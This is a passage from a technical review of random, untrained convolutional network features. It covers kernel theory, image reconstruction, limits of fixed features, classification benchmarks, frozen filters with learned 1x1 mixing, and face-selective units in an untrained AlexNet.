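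Subtracting the averages does not fully undo the damage in deeper layers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two somewhat similar inputs start with a cosine of 0.49. Unrelated inputs reach that value after two layers, so the similar pair is always two layers ahead. After ten layers its cosine is 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the unrelated pair. Subtracting the similarity of unrelated inputs and rescaling gives (0.897 − 0.872)/(1 − 0.872), or about 0.20, down from 0.49. With more layers this value tends to zero, and only nearly identical inputs remain distinguishable from unrelated ones. A classifier needs the intermediate similarities, because two photographs of different dogs are never nearly identical.

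This is one reason deep random stacks can lose useful information, and it may contribute to their collapse on ImageNet. Finite width adds to the problem because every layer has a random error of order 1/√m, and the useful differences become small enough for these errors to matter.

A few random layers can nevertheless help. Cho and Saul tested support vector machines with up to six layers of the formula on two sets of small greyscale images, one of rectangles and one of convex and non-convex shapes. Versions with several layers often made fewer errors than those with one. On the second set, error rates ranged from 17.15% to 20.51%, compared with 19.13% for a standard Gaussian kernel. Cho and Saul computed the similarities exactly, so their method had no sampling error to amplify. For fully connected networks in general, *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) argues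 that the kernels of deep and shallow ReLU networks can approximate essentially the same functions.

### Design choices that slow the drift

Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, describe the drift as ending at a fixed point where every pair of different inputs looks equally similar, so the kernel function contains no information about the training data. How fast a network gets there depends on the variances of its weights and biases. For most settings it converges exponentially with depth, but on a critical line between two regimes it follows a much slower power law. ReLU layers without biases behave like the slow case. The formula above implies that, at large depths, the angle between two inputs shrinks roughly as 3π divided by the number of layers.

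Changing the nonlinearity also helps. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope a instead of setting them to zero, which reduces the shared positive part. For inputs at right angles, the cosine after one layer becomes (1 − a)²/(π(1 + a²)), which is 0.20 for a = 0.2 and 0.06 for a = 0.5. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, used tailored rectifiers to train very deep plain networks whose accuracy did not fall with depth, as it did with the older method of choosing the variances on the critical line.

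A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which keeps part of the original geometry. If the two parts have equal size and the layer's output passes through another set of random weights before the addition, the new cosine between two inputs is the average of the old cosine and the one the layer alone would give. Inputs at right angles therefore reach a cosine of only 0.16 instead of 0.32. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) treats skip connections, normalisation layers, special activation functions and initialisation schemes as incomplete ways of shaping a network's kernel function at initialisation.

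These two papers are about making networks trainable. It is plausible from the kernel formula that the same choices improve a network that stays random, but neither paper tests this.

### Convolution: weight sharing matters only with pooling

The formula so far describes layers in which every unit is connected to the whole input. Novak and colleagues derived the corresponding theory for convolutional networks as the number of channels goes to infinity, as did Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison (2018) in *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes*. In this limit, a random network's outputs for any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution over random draws of the weights. Such a random function is called a Gaussian process, and its covariance is a kernel function.

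Let K(α, α′) be the expected product, in one layer, of the response to image x at position α and the response to image x′ at position α′. Each convolutional layer changes K in two steps. It first averages K(α + β, α′ + β) over all offsets β inside the filter, because the filter uses the same weight for a given offset at both positions. It then applies the ReLU formula to the result.

If the readout doesn't pool, it has a separate weight for every channel and position. The inner product of the two images' features then multiplies responses only at matching positions, so it needs only the values K(α, α). These can be calculated without the others, because when α = α′ in one layer, the first step compares only matching positions in the layer below. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used this to calculate the kernel with about as much compute as running the network with one filter per layer.

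If every position has its own independent random filter, as in a locally connected network, the values K(α, α) do not change, because the filter at each position still comes from the same distribution. Only the comparisons between different positions change, and the readout does not use them. Novak and colleagues conclude that, without pooling, infinitely wide random networks have the same kernel function with or without weight sharing.

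Global average pooling averages each channel over all positions before the readout, so the inner product includes K(α, α′) for every pair of positions. Suppose two images are black except for one bright dot each, and the dots are far apart. A random layer with pooling gives both images exactly the same features, because each filter responds to the dot in the same way at either position. Without pooling, the responses to the two dots are at different positions, so the cosine between the feature vectors is 0.

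The 2011 proof also relies on weight sharing and pooling, but it pools squared responses. Average pooling in the kernel theory works without squaring because ReLU responses are never negative, so they cannot cancel.

The effect is large on CIFAR-10. Novak and colleagues report the following test errors for their best models of each kind:

| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
| Infinitely wide random network, fully connected | 41.06% |
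| Infinitely wide random network, convolutional, no pooling | 32.86% |
| Infinitely wide random network, convolutional, with pooling | 22.57% |
| Trained convolutional network, with pooling | 14.85% |

The first three models learn only the equivalent of a readout. Local filters alone remove about eight percentage points of error, pooling removes another ten, and training the filters removes about eight more. Training also makes weight sharing useful again in networks without pooling. The best trained network without pooling had an error rate of 17.64%, far below that of its random counterpart, and Novak and colleagues conjecture that weight sharing contributes to the difference.

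Calculating the kernel exactly with pooling takes a lot of computation, because a 32 × 32 image has about a million pairs of positions. Novak and colleagues therefore also estimated the kernel from finite random networks, an approach similar to Rahimi and Recht's. The variance of the estimate was inversely proportional to the total number of channels, so the error again followed the 1/√m rule. The variance fell more slowly for networks with shared weights, which contain fewer independent random numbers.

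Such a kernel function can still classify well when the network is deep. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues computed the kernel function for a 32-layer residual network, which has skip connections, and it reached 0.84% error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These digits are easy to classify, however, and Novak and colleagues reached 0.88% without skip connections.

Pooling can discard detail. Mairal's *A Kernel Point of View on Convolutional Neural Networks, part II* gives conditions under which a deep convolutional kernel representation tolerates shifts but still allows the image to be recovered. The total amount of pooling should be large, but each layer should reduce the resolution only slightly. Because the pooling scale can still grow exponentially with depth, several such layers pool as much as one coarse layer and lose less detail.

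### Rebuilding images from random networks

He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, tested how much of an image survives in a random network's responses. They gave VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers, random Gaussian weights and replaced its max-pooling with average pooling. They recorded one layer's responses to a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a white-noise image by gradient descent until its responses matched, keeping the weights fixed.

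They recovered photographically accurate images from every convolutional and pooling layer, but only rough contours from the first two fully connected layers. With the trained version of VGG, the same procedure rarely recovered even contours from the fifth pooling layer, and doubling the steps to 4,000 did not improve the reconstructions.

For each layer of their main network, they drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a single reference image of a monkey. This selection made the results more stable, but random weights without it also gave smaller reconstruction errors than the trained network did.

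The experiment is compatible with the drift of the cosines because reconstruction and classification have different requirements. Gradient descent on the pixels can exploit tiny differences between responses because the recorded responses contain no noise. A readout trained on limited examples has to find differences that carry over to new images, and small ones are easily lost among the others. So deep random layers can retain most of the image while making its useful similarities to other images hard to read out.

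The size of the layers also helps. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2017) lists the dimensions for VGG-16, a slightly shallower related network. An input image has 154,587 numbers, the fourth block of convolutions produces 430,592, and the fifth produces 115,200. Most of the convolutional layers therefore have more than enough numbers to store the image.

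In this follow-up, they trained a second network to rebuild images from the responses, instead of adjusting pixels one image at a time. The reconstruction error grew slowly with depth for random VGG and rose sharply for trained VGG. They interpret this as a sign that training discards information that does not help classification. They also tried a random decoder, which recovered contours from the first three blocks and very little from deeper ones. Using more channels improved the results, which is consistent with the theory of random features.

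He, Wang and Hopcroft also synthesised textures by a similar procedure, except that the new image has to match only the correlations between channels, summed over all positions. For a channel paired with itself, this is the sum of its squared responses over the whole image, which is square pooling on the largest possible scale. The sums record which patterns occur but not where. With random weights, the textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals, although trained weights did slightly better on neatly arranged patterns such as stacked cargo. Another group's earlier attempt with random weights had produced only noise, and He, Wang and Hopcroft suspect that group weighted the layers badly.

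The deep image prior, a later method for restoring damaged pictures, is a different kind of evidence because it starts with a random network but then fits the weights to each picture.

### What fixed random features cannot learn

Even if random features preserve an image, a linear readout may need an enormous number of them to compute the target function. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, begin with a linear case. The target is the response of one linear unit with d weights, and the features are r random linear units. The readout can only combine the r random directions, and if r is at most d/2, the best combination almost certainly leaves at least a quarter of the target's squared signal unexplained. Gradient descent on the unit's weights solves this problem easily.

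Their main theorem replaces the linear unit with a single ReLU unit. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target has a weight vector of length d³ and a suitable bias. If a readout on r features approximates this target with a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then

r · max|u_i| ≥ exp(c·d)/(200d⁴),

where the u_i are the readout's weights and c is a constant. The readout thus needs exponentially many features, exponentially large weights, or both. This holds for random networks of any depth, provided that the features do not themselves have exponentially large values. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the condition on the weights is unnecessary.

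The proof uses a rapidly oscillating wave in a random direction, which has almost no correlation with any function fixed in advance. A modest combination of fixed features therefore cannot approximate it. But a sum of about 6d² ReLU units can produce the wave, so if the features could approximate every unit well, they could approximate the wave too. There must therefore be at least one unit that they cannot approximate well.

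The theorem requires a very accurate approximation. For d = 10, the target's weighted input has a standard deviation of 1,000, but the mean squared error may not exceed 0.02. Random features may still capture the unit's coarse shape without meeting this requirement. In the same paper, Yehudai and Shamir prove that networks that stay near their random starting weights can learn low-degree polynomials, although the number of units in their guarantee grows exponentially with the degree.

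Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a shorter argument that needs no condition on the readout's weights. Suppose there are N possible target functions, all of unit length and at right angles to one another. Each dimension of the feature space can account for at most one unit of squared length, summed over all N targets. With r features, a readout can therefore explain at most r/N of a target on average, so an average error of ε requires r ≥ (1 − ε)N.

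A standard example is parity, or whether an even or odd number of selected bits is set. The 2^d parity functions on d bits are mutually orthogonal under uniformly random inputs. For 20 bits and an error of 0.5, a readout needs over 500,000 features to be able to fit whichever parity function is chosen. But this example doesn't show that training the hidden weights would be better, since researchers strongly believe that ordinary gradient training can't learn parities efficiently either.

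Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proves an advantage for training that holds for every distribution of inputs. Earlier proofs assumed a particular distribution, such as the Gaussian in Yehudai and Shamir's theorem. In Barzilai's setup, the inputs are strings of m³ bits, divided into m blocks. A target rule specifies the values of some bits in each block, and the answer is "yes" if at least one block matches its specification.

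Fixed features need at least 2^(cm) dimensions, for some constant c, if a linear readout is to represent every such rule. A two-layer ReLU network learns any of the rules to a small error in at most exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))) time, which is far less than 2^(cm) for large m. The comparison is not exact, because the fixed features must get every input right while the network may make a few errors.

The training procedure is very close to the random-features method. The hidden weights start at random, change in a single noisy gradient step, and then stay fixed while the algorithm trains the readout. This step turns a small fraction of the random units into counters, whose response depends on how many bits in a relevant set are active.

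## Classification experiments with random kernels

Since 2009, experimenters have measured how accurately random networks classify photographs, which neither the proof nor the kernel theory predicts. Their results range from nearly as accurate as trained networks to barely better than chance, depending mostly on the size of the image set and which weights they trained besides the readout.

### The results of 2009

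Jarrett and colleagues passed images through one layer of random filters, followed by rectification, pooling and a step that normalises each response by the activity around it. A linear classifier trained on the output reached 53% accuracy on Caltech-101. Learning the filters from unlabelled images and then adjusting them with labels raised accuracy only to 54.2%.

The trained filters were a weak comparison, though, because Caltech-101 supplies only about 3,000 training images. LeCun's low score for a fully supervised network suggests that filters learn poorly from so few. The near tie could mean that random filters are good, or that the training set was too small to produce better ones.

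Saxe and colleagues cite a second precedent, *A High-Throughput Screening Approach* by Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009). Pinto's group generated 7,500 three-layer networks with randomly chosen designs and trained each one's filters on unlabeled video. For every patch of video, the filter that matched it best shifted slightly towards it. A linear support vector machine then learned to tell rendered cars from rendered planes. Among the 2,500 networks whose results the paper shows in detail, scores ranged from 50% (chance) to more than 80%.

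None of these networks kept its random filters, so the published paper reports no score for untrained ones. Saxe and colleagues state that random weights did only slightly worse in these experiments, but their source is a personal communication from James DiCarlo, one of the paper's four authors. The paper itself supports only the weaker claim that success did not depend on one particular set of filters, since the five best designs in that group kept roughly the same accuracy when Pinto and colleagues retrained them from new random starting filters or on different video clips. The range from 50% to 80% isn't purely an effect of architecture either, because the random choices included the settings of the learning rule.

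### Removing the convolution

If frequency preference and shift tolerance make random filters useful, removing these properties should reduce accuracy. Saxe and colleagues tested this with the modified network described earlier, which differs from the convolutional one only in having a separate random filter at each image position. Its pooling units sum the squares of unrelated responses, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that their best input is a wave.

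They evaluated 11 of the 24 possible combinations of filter size, pooling size and stride. For each, they drew ten convolutional and ten non-convolutional networks on NORB-mono (one image of each stereo pair, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels) and five of each on CIFAR-10-mono (the greyscale version). The convolutional networks were better by an average of 3.8 ± 0.29 points on NORB-mono and 1.5 ± 0.93 points on CIFAR-10-mono.

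The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. The non-convolutional networks still did significantly better than a support vector machine trained on raw pixels, which scored 72.6% on NORB-mono and 28.2% on CIFAR-10-mono. The best convolutional network with random filters reached 53.2% on CIFAR-10-mono, 25 points above the pixels. This gain isn't directly comparable with the 1.5 points, which are an average over 11 designs. Still, convolution would have to matter about eight times as much in the best design as it does on average to account for even half of the gain. Saxe and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their numbers that the mechanism in their proof explains only part of why random features beat pixels.

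The ablation could understate the mechanism's effect because it averages over 11 designs, some of which probably fall outside the conditions where the theorem applies well. The grid includes strides of 2 and pooling regions that are small compared with the filters. The ablation also removes frequency preference and exact shift tolerance together, so it doesn't show which of them the classifier was using.

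Squaring is a likely source of the remaining gain. For a unit without convolution, the response is Σ (f_i·x_i)², where x_i is the small patch at position i and f_i the random filter there. Averaged over random draws, this equals the variance of a weight times Σ ‖x_i‖², a measure of the region's contrast. Individual units deviate randomly from this average. A linear classifier on pixels cannot compute such squared responses. If pixel values are relative to mid-grey and a light toy on a dark ground becomes a dark toy on a light ground, every pixel changes sign, and so does the weighted sum that a linear classifier uses, but the squared responses stay the same. The classifier on top of the pooling units thus gets thousands of local, nonlinear measurements, and it does better than one on pixels even when no unit prefers a frequency.

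### Random and trained filters in the same design

Saxe and colleagues also trained the same 11 designs, first learning filters without labels, using topographic independent component analysis, and then fine-tuning them with labels for 80 steps. Training improved every design on both image sets. On CIFAR-10-mono, the best trained network reached 59.5%, compared with 53.2% for the best random one. They stopped the fine-tuning early to save time, so longer training might have widened the gap.

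Many trained networks did worse than random networks with a different architecture. The choice of filter size, stride and pooling region could matter more than learning the filters, and Saxe and colleagues used this finding to search for good architectures with little computation.

Their best-known score is 95.2% accuracy on the full NORB set, from a single random layer with 48 filters followed by square pooling and a linear classifier. Published results at the time included 97.2% for a method based on clustering image patches, 94.4% for Jarrett and colleagues' convolutional network and 88.4% for support vector machines.

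Saxe and colleagues took their design from a trained network that scored 96.1%, which makes it the closest comparison. Their random version differed in being fully convolutional and in having 48 sets of filters instead of 16. Random filters therefore came within a percentage point of learned ones, but with three times as many channels and in a design that another group had already found to work well with training. NORB is also a fairly easy test, as the high score for raw pixels on its reduced version indicates.

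### ImageNet and deeper networks

The near ties come from small networks and small image sets. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, asked whether near ties would also occur in a deep network trained on ImageNet. They used an eight-layer network of the AlexNet type, kept the first n layers at their random starting values and trained all the layers above. These trained layers help the random filters far more than a linear readout does. Accuracy still fell quickly with one and then two random layers, and it was close to chance with three or more.

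Freezing alone does not explain the fall. In the same paper, Yosinski and colleagues copied the first two layers from a network trained on 500 other ImageNet classes, froze them and trained the rest, and accuracy barely dropped. The first two layers need good filters, but these can come from a different task. Even filters transferred from a very different task, such as recognising man-made objects instead of natural ones, worked better than random filters.

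They attribute their disagreement with Jarrett and colleagues to overfitting. On Caltech-101, Jarrett and colleagues' trained networks may have overfitted the few training images, which made the random filters look good by comparison. To check whether their own network was also overfitting, they trained it on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet. Accuracy was 38.4% with 250 images per class, 54.1% with 1,000 and 55.2% with the full set of up to 1,300. The curve had nearly levelled off, so they concluded that their network was not overfitting badly. The experiment doesn't show that Jarrett and colleagues' networks were overfitting, but LeCun's low score for supervised training on Caltech-101 suggests they were.

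The network was hard to train, so its chance-level scores can't establish that the random layers had lost the information needed for classification. A footnote in the paper records that the training loss of the network with three random layers never converged, so this score reflects a failed training run. The same architecture could also fail with no random layers. When Yosinski and colleagues trained it on 5 to 100 images per class, it stayed at chance, about 0.1%, even though it reached about 0.4% with one or two images per class. He, Wang and Hopcroft's reconstructions, described in the previous section, suggest that much of the necessary information survives the random layers.

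Yosinski and colleagues caution that their setup differed from that of Jarrett and colleagues. They used ReLU, whereas Jarrett and colleagues took the absolute value of a squashing function and never tested more than two random layers. The layers also differed in size and number. Yosinski and colleagues think that other layer sizes and other random starting weights might do much better. One plausible problem is the scale of the weights. AlexNet's fixed standard deviation of 0.01 makes signals shrink from layer to layer, and if Yosinski and colleagues' network started that way, its frozen layers could never correct the shrinkage.

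In a later experiment, badly scaled weights cannot explain the low accuracy. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) used ResNets, deep networks with skip connections, whose normalisation layers keep signals at a steady size whatever the scale of the weights. In a 200-layer ResNet, only the output layer, with about two million weights, was trained, and the other weights were left random. The network classified 0.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the right class was among its five best guesses for 2.7%, compared with 0.1% and 0.5% by chance. This fits the drift described in the kernel theory, in which deep random layers make all images look alike.

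### Many filters instead of many layers

If depth hurts random features, one alternative is a single layer with a very large number of filters. Xue and Roshan tried this in *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks*. Their best network for CIFAR-10 has 100,000 random 5 × 5 filters. It applies each filter at every position of the image and keeps only the sign of the response. Averaging the signs over all positions gives one number per filter, which depends on the share of the image's patches that lie on one side of a random plane in the space of patches. A linear support vector machine then classifies the image from these 100,000 numbers.

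This network scored 76.4% on CIFAR-10 and 53.3% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Adding a second random layer of 5 × 5 filters lowered accuracy to 70.1% and 47.5%, respectively. With 3 × 3 filters, the second layer made little difference.

The averaging step makes each feature insensitive to where a patch occurs, but the network does no squaring, so Theorem 2.1 doesn't apply. The network approximates a kernel function with pooling, and its score is close to the 77.4% that Novak and colleagues reached with infinitely many channels. The architectures differ, so the similar scores may be partly a coincidence.

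As Xue and Roshan added filters, training accuracy reached 100% early and stayed there, while test accuracy kept rising. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) reports nearly perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with between 2,048 and 4,096 random features. Separating the training images with a linear readout is therefore a weak test of random features, since Xue and Roshan needed many times more filters to get good accuracy on new images.

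Their results also support the overfitting explanation. On STL10, which has only 5,000 training images, the random network did about as well as trained networks that used no augmentation (extra training images made by altering the originals), and better than a trained DenseNet40. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the trained networks did better. Random filters also gain less from augmentation. When Xue and Roshan added ten flipped or rotated copies of each STL10 image, the random network's accuracy didn't improve, because the copies had nearly the same features as the originals.

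### Why learned mixing regains accuracy

In every random network described so far, training begins only after the last random layer. Many modern architectures make it possible to interleave random and trained layers, because they split convolution into two operations. A spatial convolution covers a neighbourhood of pixels, while a 1×1 (pointwise) convolution forms weighted sums across the channels at a single position. Experimenters can freeze the spatial filters at their random values and train the 1×1 weights.

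The reason this works is that convolution is linear. Applying two filters f and g to an image x and then adding the outputs with weights a and b gives the same result as applying a single filter,

a·(f ∗ x) + b·(g ∗ x) = (a·f + b·g) ∗ x,

where ∗ stands for convolution. The 1×1 layer can thus build new filters out of random ones without changing them.

The two random filters from the first section, (0.4, −1.3) and (0.7, 0.5), add up to the textbook example's edge detector, (1, −1), when multiplied by 1.081 and 0.811. On the row with the black band, the same combination of their outputs is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0 up to rounding. Scaling and adding two filters with two weights each can produce every filter of this size unless one of the two is a multiple of the other, which has probability zero for random draws.

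There should generally be at least as many random filters as each filter has weights. A 3 × 3 filter over c channels has 9c weights, so linear combinations of 9c random filters suffice to build any filter of that shape. This reverses the linear case of Yehudai and Shamir's argument, in which a readout on too few random directions misses part of its target. The number of random filters needed would be enormous for a whole photograph, but it is practical for a small filter.

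If ReLU comes between the random filters and the mixing weights, the weighted sum is no longer equivalent to the output of a single filter, because ReLU sets negative responses to zero. A linear readout at the end of a random network always comes after ReLU, so it can reweight the features but can't change the filters that produced them. In a deep random network, it affects only the last layer's features. Trained mixing after every layer lets each layer supply the next one with useful inputs.

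With only just enough random filters to express every target filter, training is slow because some targets need large coefficients that almost cancel, which gradient descent takes a long time to find. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of a random matrix estimates how unevenly the layer treats different targets. For 16 input channels, a filter has 144 weights, and with exactly 144 random filters this ratio is typically in the hundreds. With 2,048 filters it drops to about 1.7. Extra random filters therefore continue to help training even when the existing ones can in principle express every target.

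### Frozen filters in standard networks

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *Rethinking 1×1 Convolutions*, froze the spatial filters of standard architectures at random values and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, the networks with a 1×1 convolution after each spatial one (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a wide version of ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2) lost 1.6 to 1.9 points of accuracy compared with full training. The networks without one (ResNet-14, ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and ResNet-34) lost at least 16 points.

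The same division appears on ImageNet, where all results come from single runs:

| Network | 1×1 mixing after spatial filters | Random spatial filters | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | 36.5% | 71.9% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 74.5% | 79.5% |
| ResNeXt-50 | yes | 76.6% | 79.8% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | yes | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| MobileNet v3 | yes | 68.4% | 76.6% |

These networks have normalisation and ReLU between the spatial filters and the mixing weights, so the argument from linearity holds only approximately for them. To test it without these intervening operations, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced every spatial convolution with a block of more random filters followed directly by a 1×1 layer. An expansion factor E sets the number of random filters per output channel. By the rule above, 3 × 3 filters need E = 9 when a layer has equal numbers of input and output channels.

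A revised version of the paper, Gavrikov and Keuper's *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023), reports this experiment for a variant of ResNet-18 on ImageNet:

| Random filters per output channel | Block not used | 1 | 8 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial filters frozen | 37.85% | 61.28% | 71.30% | 72.46% | 72.31% |
| Spatial filters trained | 72.60% | 71.82% | 71.88% | 71.94% | – |

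The missing entry needed more memory than was available. With E = 1, the random filters span only a ninth of the space of possible filters, but accuracy still rises by 23 points. At E = 8 they span almost all of it, and the network is 1.3 points behind the fully trained original. The further gain to 72.46% at E = 64 can't come from new filters, since E = 9 is enough to represent them all, but one would expect it if extra filters make training easier.

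On CIFAR-10, with E = 128, a frozen ResNet-20 reached 91.89%, compared with 91.60% for the ordinary network and 91.39% for a network with the same blocks but trained filters. The margin over the ordinary network is about as large as the variation between its runs, so the two are best regarded as tied. The network with trained filters scored lower than the frozen one, even though its blocks can compute everything that frozen blocks can. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute this to overfitting. They found that the trained blocks had many near-copies of a few filter patterns, while mixtures of frozen random filters stayed more varied.

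A large expansion increases the number of trained weights. An ordinary 3 × 3 layer with c channels in and out trains 9c² weights, while a frozen block with expansion E trains E·c², about fourteen times as many at E = 128. The frozen network in the CIFAR-10 experiment trains 4.2 million of its 38.4 million weights. Freezing the spatial filters therefore moves the learning to another part of the network without making it less demanding in this setting.

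Larger filters need more mixing. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the gap between frozen and trained filters grew as filter size increased from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and shrank as E increased. In the first version of the paper, a gap remained for 9 × 9 filters even at E = 128, but in the revised version frozen filters eventually caught up. Trained 9 × 9 filters vary mostly at the centre, while independent random weights vary equally everywhere, and they argue that mixtures of such random filters can't reproduce sharp patterns. But once E reaches 81, mixtures can produce any 9 × 9 pattern, so the difficulty must come from training, which starts from evenly spread weights and has to cancel the outer ones. Even at E = 128, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value for 9 × 9 filters is about 9.

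### Frequencies or independence

Many networks now use depthwise convolution, which applies each spatial filter to a single channel and leaves a 1×1 layer to combine the channels. Cazenavette and colleagues tested frozen random spatial filters in such networks, and their results agree with Gavrikov and Keuper's. Training only the 1×1 layers gave accuracy close to that of full training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap disappeared as they widened the networks. Training the spatial filters and freezing random 1×1 layers gave far lower accuracy, partly because the 1×1 layers contain most of the weights.

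One suggested explanation for why random filters work is that a large bank of them covers all frequencies. *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) offers a different explanation, extending the counting argument to depthwise filters. When channels are redundant, a layer doesn't need extra filters for each one. Let each filter have f × f weights, and let k be the rank of the layer's input, roughly the number of channels that are not mixtures of other channels. If the layer contains f² linearly independent filters, with at least k copies of each, then training only the mixing weights can produce every output that trained filters could.

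Cazenavette and colleagues trained ConvMixer networks on ImageNet with 8 × 8 filters and 512 channels, for which the condition allows an input rank of at most 512/64 = 8. The real inputs probably have a higher rank, which may be why these networks performed slightly worse than fully trained ones.

Two experiments favour the explanation based on independence over the one based on frequencies. *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) compares several kinds of frozen filter in ConvMixer. One kind, the random impulse filter, has a single 1 at a random position and zeros elsewhere, so it only shifts its channel. Networks with these filters did about as well as networks with other random filters or learned ones. An impulse contains all frequencies equally, so a pooling unit above it has no preferred frequency. The property in Saxe and colleagues' theorem therefore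 does not explain why frozen filters work under learned mixing.

In the other experiment, Cazenavette and colleagues set every spatial filter to the identity, which passes its channel on unchanged, and accuracy collapsed. The identity filter is an impulse at the centre and also covers every frequency, so covering the frequencies is not enough. Identical filters can't form new combinations, and without spatial filtering the mixing layers process each position in isolation.

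One result fits the independence account less well. Accuracy dropped sharply when every input channel received the same nine random 3 × 3 filters. Nine random 3 × 3 filters are almost certainly linearly independent, so the network could still build any filter for any channel if nothing nonlinear comes between them and the mixing weights. The difficulty of training may again explain the drop. A shared set has the same weak directions in every channel, while separate sets have different ones and can compensate for each other. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute the drop to the overlap in frequencies instead, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

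### Scaling without mixing

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos trained only the two batch normalisation parameters of each channel, γ and β, and left every filter and even the output layer at random values. Batch normalisation rescales the responses in each channel to a mean of zero and a variance of one, measured over a batch of images, then multiplies them by γ and adds β.

A 110-layer ResNet with 1.7 million weights reached 93.3% on CIFAR-10 with full training, and 69.5% when only its 8,300 γ and β values were trained. In the second case the output layer was random, as in the fully random network that scored 10.0%, but training could adjust the features below it to suit its arbitrary weights. Accuracy rose with depth, from 48% at 14 layers to 82% at 866, while widening the 14-layer network 32-fold gave 73%. Deep random networks thus stop getting worse with depth when some parameters in every layer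 are trained.

Accuracy depended on which parameters were trained. As a control, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of γ and β, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 points lower. Each γ rescales a whole random feature, or removes it if γ is zero. Between a quarter and a third of the γ values ended up within 0.01 of zero, and setting them to exactly zero didn't change the accuracy, so much of the learning consisted of choosing which random features to ignore.

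Selection and scaling can't form new filters, however, which limits accuracy on ImageNet. The best of these networks reached a top-5 accuracy of 32%. Training the output layer as well raised top-5 accuracy to 57% and top-1 accuracy to 32%. Gavrikov and Keuper's frozen ResNet-18, with no mixing after its spatial filters, reached a similar accuracy of 36.5%.

### Where random filters stand now

The following scores show how accuracy depends on what the experimenters trained. The networks differ in size, so small differences between rows mean little.

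| Trained weights | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, best guess | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% (chance) | Leutenegger (CIFAR-10) |
| Linear readout | 76.4% | 0.8% | Xue and Roshan; Frankle and colleagues |
| Normalisation scales and shifts, output layer on ImageNet | 82% | 32% | Frankle and colleagues |
| Everything except spatial filters, with 1×1 mixing | 91.9% | 76.7% | Gavrikov and Keuper |
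| Everything | 91.6% | 80.1% | Gavrikov and Keuper |

Fixed random features with a linear readout are still far less accurate than trained networks. They trail by some 15 points or more on CIFAR-10, and the deep random networks tested here perform very poorly on ImageNet. Networks that combine random spatial filters with learned mixing do better, but they have millions of trained weights and cannot usefully be called untrained.

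Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the second result to newer designs. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes a ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern convolutional network with depthwise filters, that uses only eight different spatial filters. With these filters frozen during 300 training passes through ImageNet, the network reached 82.7% accuracy, about the same as with full training. With eight idealised filters derived from a mathematical model of receptive fields, it reached 82.5%.

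These filters are eight designed patterns rather than random draws. In the run with idealised filters, a fully trained copy of the network determined which pattern each channel used. The result supports the view that spatial filters need little learning, but the choice of patterns carried over some of the benefit of training.

Learning some of the spatial filters can still help. *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors* (2026) compares medical image segmentation networks with all, some or none of their depthwise filters frozen. Segmentation networks mark the outline of a structure instead of naming a class. Every partly frozen network did better than the fully frozen one, and which layers were frozen made no measurable difference. In a separate test, a penalty on spatial weights cut the share that the network kept from 72% to 11%, again with no measurable loss in performance.

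## Recordings of single units: faces and objects

The classification experiments scored whole networks, whereas neuroscientists usually record from one neuron at a time while an animal looks at pictures. In monkeys they have found neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects, but they disagree about whether this selectivity requires visual experience. Human infants prefer to look at face-like patterns, which suggests that some selectivity exists from the start, but monkeys that grew up without seeing faces did not develop normal face-selective regions. Experience is hard to control in animals, but Baek and colleagues could remove it altogether in AlexNet by leaving the network's weights random.

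### Face units in an untrained AlexNet

Their greyscale pictures came in six categories: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They adapted them from fLoc, a localizer set that brain-imaging researchers use to find regions that respond most strongly to one category. To rule out units that respond most strongly to faces only because the face pictures are brighter or larger, they matched the categories in luminance, contrast, object size and position, and placed each object on a background of scrambled noise.

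A rank-sum test, which depends on the order of the responses rather than their size, compared each unit's responses to 200 faces with its responses to 200 pictures from each of the other categories. A unit counted as face-selective if P was below 0.001 in every comparison. Across 100 random networks, the last convolutional layer, Conv5, contained 250 ± 63 face-selective units, or about 0.58% of its 43,264 units.

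Most of the 250 units do respond more to these faces than to these other pictures. If all six categories produced the same distribution of responses, a unit would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing any one comparison in the right direction. About 22 units in the layer would pass that comparison by chance, and far fewer would pass all five. Song and colleagues had also found face units in a shuffled AlexNet, using 15 non-face categories.

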